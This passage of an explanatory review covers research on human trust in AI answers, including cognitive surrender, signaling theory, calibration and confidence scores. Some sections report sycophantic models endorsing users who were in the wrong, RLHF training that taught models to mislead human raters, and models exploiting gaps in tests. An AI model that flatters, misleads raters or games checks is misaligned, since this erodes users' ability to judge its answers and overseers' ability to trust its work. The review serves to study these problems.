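Incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering paid only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. When the researchers repeated these rules before every question, people who could consult the AI did so less often, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. They declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without the AI declined 41% of the time under the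 same rules. On average, those with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and those without it about 3 cents.

### Answers adopted with little scrutiny

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that people can solve by reasoning, unlike a question about the colour of a uniform. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the total would then be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

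Their three experiments and a small online repeat of the first involved 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles and could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

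People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. It was wrong half the time, so they solved about 51% overall, slightly more than people without it. But their confidence rose by 12 percentage points, more than twice as much as their accuracy, and didn't clearly fall when they happened to get more wrong answers.

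Shaw and Nave call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. They contrast it with handing over a well-defined part of a task, as when using a calculator. Across their experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73% of the time, rejected it and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7% of the time.

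The researchers counted it as surrender whenever someone followed a wrong answer, but following an answer doesn't prove that the person failed to think about it. Some participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, as many people did in the conversations that Jones and colleagues arranged. In an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw suggests that people defer partly because AI "speaks with confidence" and "carries few markers of doubt". That is plausible, but the experiments didn't compare confident answers with hesitant ones.

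The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. This lowered accuracy, but frequent chatbot users still solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, compared with 12% when it was wrong. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback.

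### Flattery and agreement

An AI can also gain trust by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

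In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. User ratings help train chatbots, so this preference can make later versions more sycophantic.

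More flattery doesn't always bring more trust. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be objective and two instructed to be sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average trust rating, 4.26, while the objective one scored 3.73. Users were more likely to lose confidence in their own view after talking to the objective chatbot. They may have trusted it less because it challenged them, as a good adviser sometimes has to.

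Agreement can mislead even someone who doesn't want praise. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains this with Bayes' rule and a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Suppose a user thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any three even numbers" are equally likely, and tells the chatbot the first guess. The chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. If it had picked at random from sequences that fit the true rule, it would always offer even numbers going up by two under the first rule, but perhaps only one time in 20 under the second. The user would then be right to think the first rule 20 times as likely as the second.

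But if the chatbot picks examples to match the user's guess, it will offer such a sequence whichever rule is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the example should not change the user's mind. A user who doesn't realise this will use a ratio of 20, and after a second example will think the first rule 400 times as likely. Each such user becomes surer of the rule they started with, but Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many of them, the share who believe each rule doesn't change.

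In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with help from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. When the chatbot gave random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% of participants discovered it. With the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about which examples to choose, only 5.9% did. When the chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking, 11.8% did. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the friendly tone, so asking a chatbot to stop flattering may not fix the problem. It would be better to ask for cases where the user's idea would fail.

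In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot moved beginners away from more of their wrong beliefs than a highly sycophantic one did. Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but not its effect on them, another case in which people's reliance on an AI did not match their trust in it.

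Flattery may also help an AI persuade people of facts. Jones and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept the AI's answer if it had flattered them in its first message. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. An AI also doesn't seem to need flattery to persuade people. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, though it flattered people in 8% of conversations on comparable questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

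### Distrust of people

Some people may turn to AI because they distrust the alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this *deferred trust*. They gave 55 students in Colombia 30 imaginary situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on somebody. For each, students chose whether to turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%, and mostly preferred AI for factual questions. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI.

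This is weak evidence that distrust of people causes trust in AI. The study was small and exploratory, and students had to pick one of the five guides, so someone who distrusted three would tend to choose one of the other two even with little trust in either. The idea is still worth testing, because distrust of one source is a poor reason to trust another. Distrusting MSNBC, for example, was no reason to believe Grok about the Boston footage. People who use a chatbot to avoid journalists may also be relying on their reporting without knowing it, since much of what chatbots find online about recent events comes from news reports.

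### Why experience teaches slowly

Ordinary use gives people little of the feedback that could lower misplaced trust, because errors are rare and people notice only some of them. Suppose a chatbot is right 98% of the time and a user checks one answer in ten, chosen at random. Out of 500 answers, about 10 would be wrong, and the user would check 50 and find one error on average. Someone who asks ten questions a day would find an error about every seven weeks, and would have a 36% chance of finding none in the first 500 answers.

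Learning which questions are risky takes even longer. Suppose 10 of the 500 questions are about new footage, and the chatbot gets 4 of those wrong. The user will check about one of the ten, and that answer is more likely to be right than wrong. It could take years to learn from checking alone that the chatbot is bad at judging footage, and by then the user would probably have a different model. Each check that finds a correct answer also gives the user a reason to check less often, which makes the next error more likely to be missed.

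Jones and colleagues describe other reasons why feedback is scarce. People usually ask about things they don't know, so they are unlikely to spot a mistake. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was to blame. Many historical, political and personal questions never get a clear answer. Many people also never see corrections of public verdicts. Someone who saw a screenshot of Grok's claim about the Boston clip but not BBC Verify's report might have counted the claim as another right answer.

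### Were people wrong to follow the AI?

Researchers plant errors because natural ones are too rare to study easily. If 300 people each ask a chatbot seven questions and it is wrong 2% of the time, they will see only about 42 wrong answers in total. But planted errors also make it harder to say that people trusted the AI too much, because their experience of ordinary chatbots gave them no reason to expect so many errors. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the one Marcoccia and colleagues used was wrong nearly every time.

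Suppose someone who solves 46% of Shaw and Nave's puzzles expects a chatbot to solve 95% of them. By that estimate, if their answers differ and their errors are independent, the chatbot is about 22 times as likely as the person to be right. Following it would be reasonable, even though the researchers had secretly made it unreliable. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. Similarly, the confidence rating of 76 in the film experiment would be sensible for people who expected the AI to know about three film details in four, even though they were right only 10% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues found that some leading models often answered most of their questions correctly. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

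The objection is weaker when people have seen the AI fail. Suppose a good adviser is right 95% of the time and a poor one half the time, and a participant in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues starts out 95% sure that the adviser is good. The chance of four errors in a row is 1 in 160,000 for a good adviser and 1 in 16 for a poor one, so after four errors the odds should be more than 500 to 1 that the adviser is poor. Yet in a group of 37 participants who had been unsure of their own answer to a fifth question, 61% then accepted the adviser's answer. About 40% of people that unsure would have switched by chance, and the group was small, so the excess is real but modest. When people were confident and right, feedback reduced switching to 21%.

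People could also have caught many of the errors without knowing anything about the AI's record. Checking the bat-and-ball answer takes one addition, and nearly half of Shaw and Nave's participants could solve the puzzles alone. Even with payment and feedback, people followed 58% of the wrong answers when they consulted the chatbot. The objection can explain part of the improvement from payment and feedback, because the feedback gave people evidence that the chatbot was unreliable. But participants in the film experiments got no feedback, so it can't explain their improvement in the same way. Money alone made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, so some must have had doubts or memories that they hadn't bothered to use. That may have been a fair choice with nothing at stake, but it would be a harmful habit when mistakes matter.

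The experiments are therefore better evidence that people fail to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones than that they trust ordinary chatbots too much overall. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants followed 93% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. This was mostly a failure to discriminate, which Guo and colleagues distinguish from relying on an AI too often. Following a more accurate AI would be more reasonable on average. But if people respond to accurate chatbots as they do to other reliable machines, they will also check them less, and will probably catch a smaller share of their errors.

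### Who resists a wrong answer

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, were harder to mislead in experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave. Shaw and Nave also found that wrong answers were less likely to mislead people who scored well on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and more likely to mislead people who said they trusted AI. Knowing a subject seemed to help less. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate on their own but no better at resisting the AI. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so better-qualified experts might do better.

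An AI is less likely to talk people out of a right answer when they are confident in it. Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI would win over 82% of those who were 50% confident, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who started with the wrong answer, greater confidence made little difference. Feeling sure still isn't enough reason for people to keep their answer, because 45% of the answers they gave to these deliberately difficult questions with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

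People can also avoid an AI's errors by not asking it. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without time pressure who used the chatbot once or never solved 51.5% of the puzzles, and the planted errors hardly affected them. Those who used it more than once solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. If the same pattern held for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, these users would solve about 77%. They would do better than the people who rarely asked as long as the chatbot was right more than about 52% of the time. People chose how often to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but avoiding a generally accurate chatbot because of its mistakes clearly means missing many correct answers.

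## What makes a signal of trustworthiness informative

If a company responds to the experiments on overtrust by making users warier of every answer its chatbot gives, they will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. But more trust "is not an intelligent aim" either, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*. The savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. People should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* points out that misplaced trust is valuable only to those who profit from deceiving others. A rise in users' trust is therefore not evidence that a chatbot has become better for them.

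To place trust well, users need *signals*, observable features of an answer or its source that they can take as evidence of correctness.

### How far a signal should move a user

A signal is informative if it appears at different rates in right and wrong answers, meaning that its likelihood ratio differs from 1. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that tidy headings appear in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, while a quotation that matches the linked page appears in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

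| | Tidy headings | Matching quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if present | 95/90, or 1.06 | 80/20, or 4 |
| Chance the answer is right if present | 90.5% | 97% |
| Likelihood ratio if absent | 5/10, or 0.5 | 20/80, or 0.25 |
| Chance the answer is right if absent | 82% | 69% |

Users can easily overestimate how useful headings are as a sign of accuracy. A user who looks back at answers with headings will find that nine out of ten were right, but the same proportion of the chatbot's answers are right overall. To find out whether headings are a sign of accuracy, the user has to compare how often right and wrong answers have them.

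Users learn the most from this signal when an answer has no quotation. Out of 1,000 answers, 260 lack one, including 80 of the 100 wrong answers. A user who carefully checked only those 260 could find 80 errors, while checking 260 answers at random would find about 26.

### Signals that cost more to fake

Some signals stay informative because they are harder to produce without the quality they signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains this with employers who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 unit to an employer and others 2. Education costs the less productive workers twice as much, counting effort as well as money.

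Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain degree and 1 to everyone else. If the degree costs less productive workers 1.5 and more productive workers 0.75, only the more productive workers will get it, because it raises pay by 1. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if nobody learned anything useful by earning the degree. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it, and employers would learn nothing.

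*A Point of View*, an essay on trust, gives a shop's promise to take back unwanted goods, no questions asked, as an example of good evidence of trustworthiness. The promise costs more for a shop with bad products, because more customers return them. An AI company could likewise promise $10 for each wrong answer that a user reports. If users reported every error, this would cost an average of 10 cents an answer for a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time and $1 an answer for one that is wrong 10% of the time. If the promise brought in an extra 50 cents an answer, only the company with the more accurate chatbot would profit from making it. But if users noticed only one error in 20, both companies would profit from the promise, and it would no longer distinguish them.

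*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) draws on similar theories from evolutionary psychology and recommends that the industry prefer "expensive" evidence of trustworthiness, such as thorough documentation, features that let users customise the system, and certificates from established review boards. It acknowledges that this could disadvantage small companies. But expense alone isn't enough, since a rich company can pay to document a bad model. A certificate is better evidence if the board tests accuracy and turns down models that do badly, because a company with an inaccurate model would then have to improve it or cheat to get one.

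Spence also distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from *indices*, which they cannot. How recently an event happened is an index. If a chatbot assesses a protest that took place an hour ago, readers have a reason to be cautious that developers can't remove by changing how the answer looks.

### When free claims are worth believing

A claim can be informative even if anyone could make it, as long as the speaker has no reason to lie. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine an employer who must give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only when she is good at it, she will describe her ability truthfully, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays more, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

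Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cases in which the speaker's and listener's interests partly conflict. If Sally wants to exaggerate her ability only slightly, she can credibly report a broad range for it but not an exact level. The closer her interests are to the listener's, the more informative her report can be.

A company has little reason to lie about which languages its chatbot's menus support, because customers would quickly find out and leave. But it wants people to think the chatbot is trustworthy whether or not it is, so the company's claim that it is trustworthy is weak evidence. The phrase "To be completely honest" at the start of a chatbot's answer is also weak evidence. The chatbot may have no interests of its own, but if people rate answers with this phrase more highly, training will make it more common in both right and wrong answers.

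Claims are more informative when users can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A chatbot can misquote a web page, but a user who opens the page will see the error. Silence can also be informative when disclosure is easy. If a company could easily publish its chatbot's accuracy on medical questions but doesn't, users have some reason to suspect that the figure is poor.

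### Polish, length and tone

When every writer was human, people learned to read good writing as a sign of effort and knowledge. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) shows that this made sense on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs. The paper measured how closely applicants for coding jobs tailored their proposals to the job. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted who would complete the job successfully.

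After language models became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written proposals became useless as signals, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI tool for writing cover letters on the same platform. After the tool appeared, the correlation between tailoring and employers' replies fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories.

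Chatbots have also made polished answers easy to produce. A model can write as fluently about a video it has misdated as about one it has dated correctly, but readers still seem to trust fluent answers more. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites similar findings that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers.

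An AI can also easily make an answer longer, but length can affect how well people spot mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people 15 AI answers to reasoning problems, seven of them with a false conclusion. People recognised wrong answers as wrong an estimated 25% of the time when the answers were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when they were long. The study had only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so the difference may come from the particular problems. Even a real difference wouldn't mean that medium-length answers are more often right.

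### How training wears a signal out

A signal can stop working once developers train for it. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and shows its calculations in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, because it usually shows them only when it knows the method. People who rate its answers notice this and give higher marks to answers with calculations. After training on their ratings, the chatbot is no more accurate, but it shows calculations in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 4 to 1.06. Users who haven't noticed the change will expect fewer than 3 errors in 100 answers with calculations and get more than 9.

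This can happen without anyone intending it. If users prefer chatbots that show their calculations, competing companies have a reason to show them whether or not accuracy improves.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found a similar effect in older models. People approved of the models' answers more often after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. People also accepted more of the wrong answers, and on a question-answering task they more often did so with complete confidence. When models trained on a more accurate reward were wrong, they misled people far less often, so the harm seems to have come from what the training rewarded.

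A signal can stay informative after a model is trained to produce it if the easiest way to produce it is to get the answer right. When developers reward a model for code that passes thorough tests, for example, the model usually has to write working code. It may also learn to exploit gaps in the tests, so developers have to keep checking that the code that passes works.

### Signals about the answer and about the source

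Test scores, audits and reputations are signals about a source in general, and they help a user choose the prior odds that an answer is right. If a chatbot correctly answers 90% of questions of some kind on a fair test, the user can start with odds of 9 to 1 that its next answer to such a question is right. But the score is the same for every answer, so it can't show which ones are wrong. A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes has the same limitation.

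A matching quotation is a signal about one answer, and it can help a user tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. To judge how likely the answer is to be right, the user also needs to know roughly how often the chatbot is right. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the chance that an answer is right to 97% if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, but only to 80% if it is right half the time.

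Knowing which cases an AI gets right can be more useful than knowing how often it is right. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time, but does better on some kinds of cases than on others. Suppose it is right on 90% of one kind and 10% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. A user who knows this can follow it on the first kind, choose the other answer on the second, and be right 90% of the time.

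### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in an AI *warranted* if the AI's trustworthiness causes that trust. Suppose well-funded companies tend to build both accurate models and attractive interfaces. A user who trusts a chatbot because of its interface may happen to trust an accurate model, but the trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model got worse. An attractive interface may still be weak evidence of accuracy as long as few companies with bad models can afford one, but it stops being evidence once those companies can copy it cheaply.

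Researchers can test whether people's trust in a model is warranted by measuring that trust, changing the model's actual quality, and measuring trust again. Jones and colleagues in effect ran a similar test of reliance and found that unsure participants accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often as its right ones.

Liao and Sundar model how users' trust in an AI can fail to match its trustworthiness. Users have to judge the AI's ability, the intentions behind it and the soundness of its reasoning from *cues*, because they can't observe these qualities directly. These cues come from the AI's answers, information about the system and the way users interact with it. Users may examine a cue carefully or apply a rule of thumb, such as assuming that a system that explains itself must be capable. They can therefore misjudge an AI either because a cue doesn't reflect its quality or because they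 misread one that does.

### Four tests for a signal

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any signal:

1. Does it track correctness, appearing more often with right answers than with wrong ones?
2. Can a developer or model fake it as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one?
3. Do users notice it?
4. Do users interpret it correctly?

Gor and colleagues' trivia competition shows how a signal can pass the first test without influencing users. They measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations. Two of the best single predictors of a correct answer were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The players' choices between explanations were easier to predict from quotation marks (70%) and similarity to the question's wording (66%). Citing specific clues was the only feature among the top predictors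 of both correctness and players' choices. However, another AI had rated understanding and coherence, which players may have found harder to judge during a game.

Making a signal prominent and easy to understand can help. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked 21 people to compare pairs of AI answers in which one answer was based on better sources. People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. They often preferred the other answer because it was clearer or more practical. When truthful notes about each answer's sources or coverage were added, the number rose to 165, but in the other 135 comparisons people still did not trust the better answer more. Some notes were explicit statements that an answer could not be traced to any source, which a company may not want to make about its own product.

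Users may also notice a signal without acting on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an AI's answers to research questions into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. Participants said they trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not clearly change. The study had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a modest change.

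## Stated confidence and admitted uncertainty

A chatbot could attach a number to each answer, such as 80% sure, to show users which answers to check. But it can produce a number whether or not the number is accurate, so users need evidence that about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% sure are correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

A source has *calibrated confidence* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The table shows results for an invented chatbot that answers 100 questions.

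| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | | | 7.5 |

The ECE is 7.5 points, or 0.075, and a perfectly calibrated chatbot would score 0. This chatbot is overconfident in every band, but ECE measures only the size of the gaps, so a chatbot that was underconfident by the same amounts would get the same score.

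ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, point out that ECE also depends on where researchers draw the bands. They prefer the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and honesty is the best policy. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, giving 70% confidence leads to an expected score of 0.21, while giving 100% leads to 0.30.

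A source can be calibrated without helping users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a second chatbot is also right on 76 of the 100 questions and states 76% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its users can't tell from its confidence which 24 answers are wrong. Users of the first chatbot could check the 20 answers with the lowest confidence and find 10 of its 24 errors, whereas checking 20 answers at random would find about 5.

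This ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called *discrimination*. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first chatbot's AUC is 0.72, and the second's is 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For short answers, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true". Companies often keep these probabilities private.

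It is easier to ask the chatbot to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chatbot, but the number is just more text that the model has learned to write. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that the number may partly reflect the wording of the request.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. One date alone could have looked like knowledge, but the disagreement showed that the model was guessing. Agreement is less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word has only one.

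### How well 2026 models do

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on 200 new multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing would have. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and gave nearly all its answers either about 25% confidence or more than 80%. Brier scores also reward accuracy, so the best models owe part of their lead to knowing more answers.

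Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 answers at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 83% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated when it stated at least 90% confidence. It did so for 97 answers, with an average confidence of 94.5%, and 95% of them were right. But of the 20 answers it gave with 80–89% confidence, only 65% were right.

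The test was small, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong because of details such as the format of a date. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be less overconfident than these figures suggest. Its confidence scores would still be little help in choosing which answers to check, because nearly all were very high.

Overconfidence was much worse on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers removed those that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average confidence was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513.

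The model's confidence still helped to rank the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. The AUC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. Some of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems, since it was more likely to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated. The model also made these forecasts before starting work, when confidence may be harder to get right than it is for a finished answer.

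*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found smaller calibration errors when models filled gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.12 to 0.13. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task but had an ECE of 0.27. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest level of confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy was less than one point. The right correction for overconfidence therefore depends on the model and the task, so a user can't simply subtract a fixed amount.

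### Why models guess, and attempts to stop them

Models can become less well calibrated during training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues explain why learning to predict text favours calibration. If a model gave some group of texts too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the error.

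Calibration at this stage doesn't prevent false statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to express uncertainty, but it often does the reverse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that tuning on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Tests add to the problem, since nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its grading instructions suggested that an answer with minor fabrications could score higher.

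"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a *confidence target* to existing tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. With a 70% chance, the average is −0.2 points, so the model should decline. Testers could vary the target and check whether the model declines more often as the target rises.

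Artificial Analysis uses a similar idea in its test of factual recall, AA-Omniscience. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones equally and doesn't penalise refusals. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered only 11% wrongly and mostly declined or partly answered the rest. Together, these figures imply that it was right on about 59% of all the questions and wrong on about 5%. A test that counted only right answers would rank Fable 5.1 higher, even though it gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

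Gemini 4 Argon did even better on that last measure, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. But a model that declined every question would score 0%, so the figure means little without the model's accuracy.

Developers can also change the reward in training. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models to give a confidence level with each answer, and combined the usual reward for being right with a Brier score, so a wrong answer loses about 0.9 points at 95% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. They reported much better calibration with no loss of accuracy. The method still rewards a guess if the model accurately reports low confidence, so a developer who wanted the chatbot to decline such questions would have to add a minimum confidence for answering.

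### How people read confidence in an answer

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. Participants read a question with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities.

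The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that was missing from their explanations. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50–63% of the time, but that choice can't explain why people were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

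In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at judging them. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance.

The hedges strongly affected people's confidence, but the researchers had assigned them without regard to the model's actual confidence. To test hedges that did reflect it, they selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the token probabilities. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People still didn't answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly themselves, because most didn't know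 enough to find a better answer even when they could see that the model's was doubtful.

The wording of a hedge may matter. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. However, a hedge helps only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

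Confidence scores can mislead people too, especially when they come from different systems. In the trivia competition that Gor and colleagues studied, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the two systems, so there was no reason to think their scores were comparable. Players rarely based a decision on the scores, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

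### Learning to correct a miscalibrated AI

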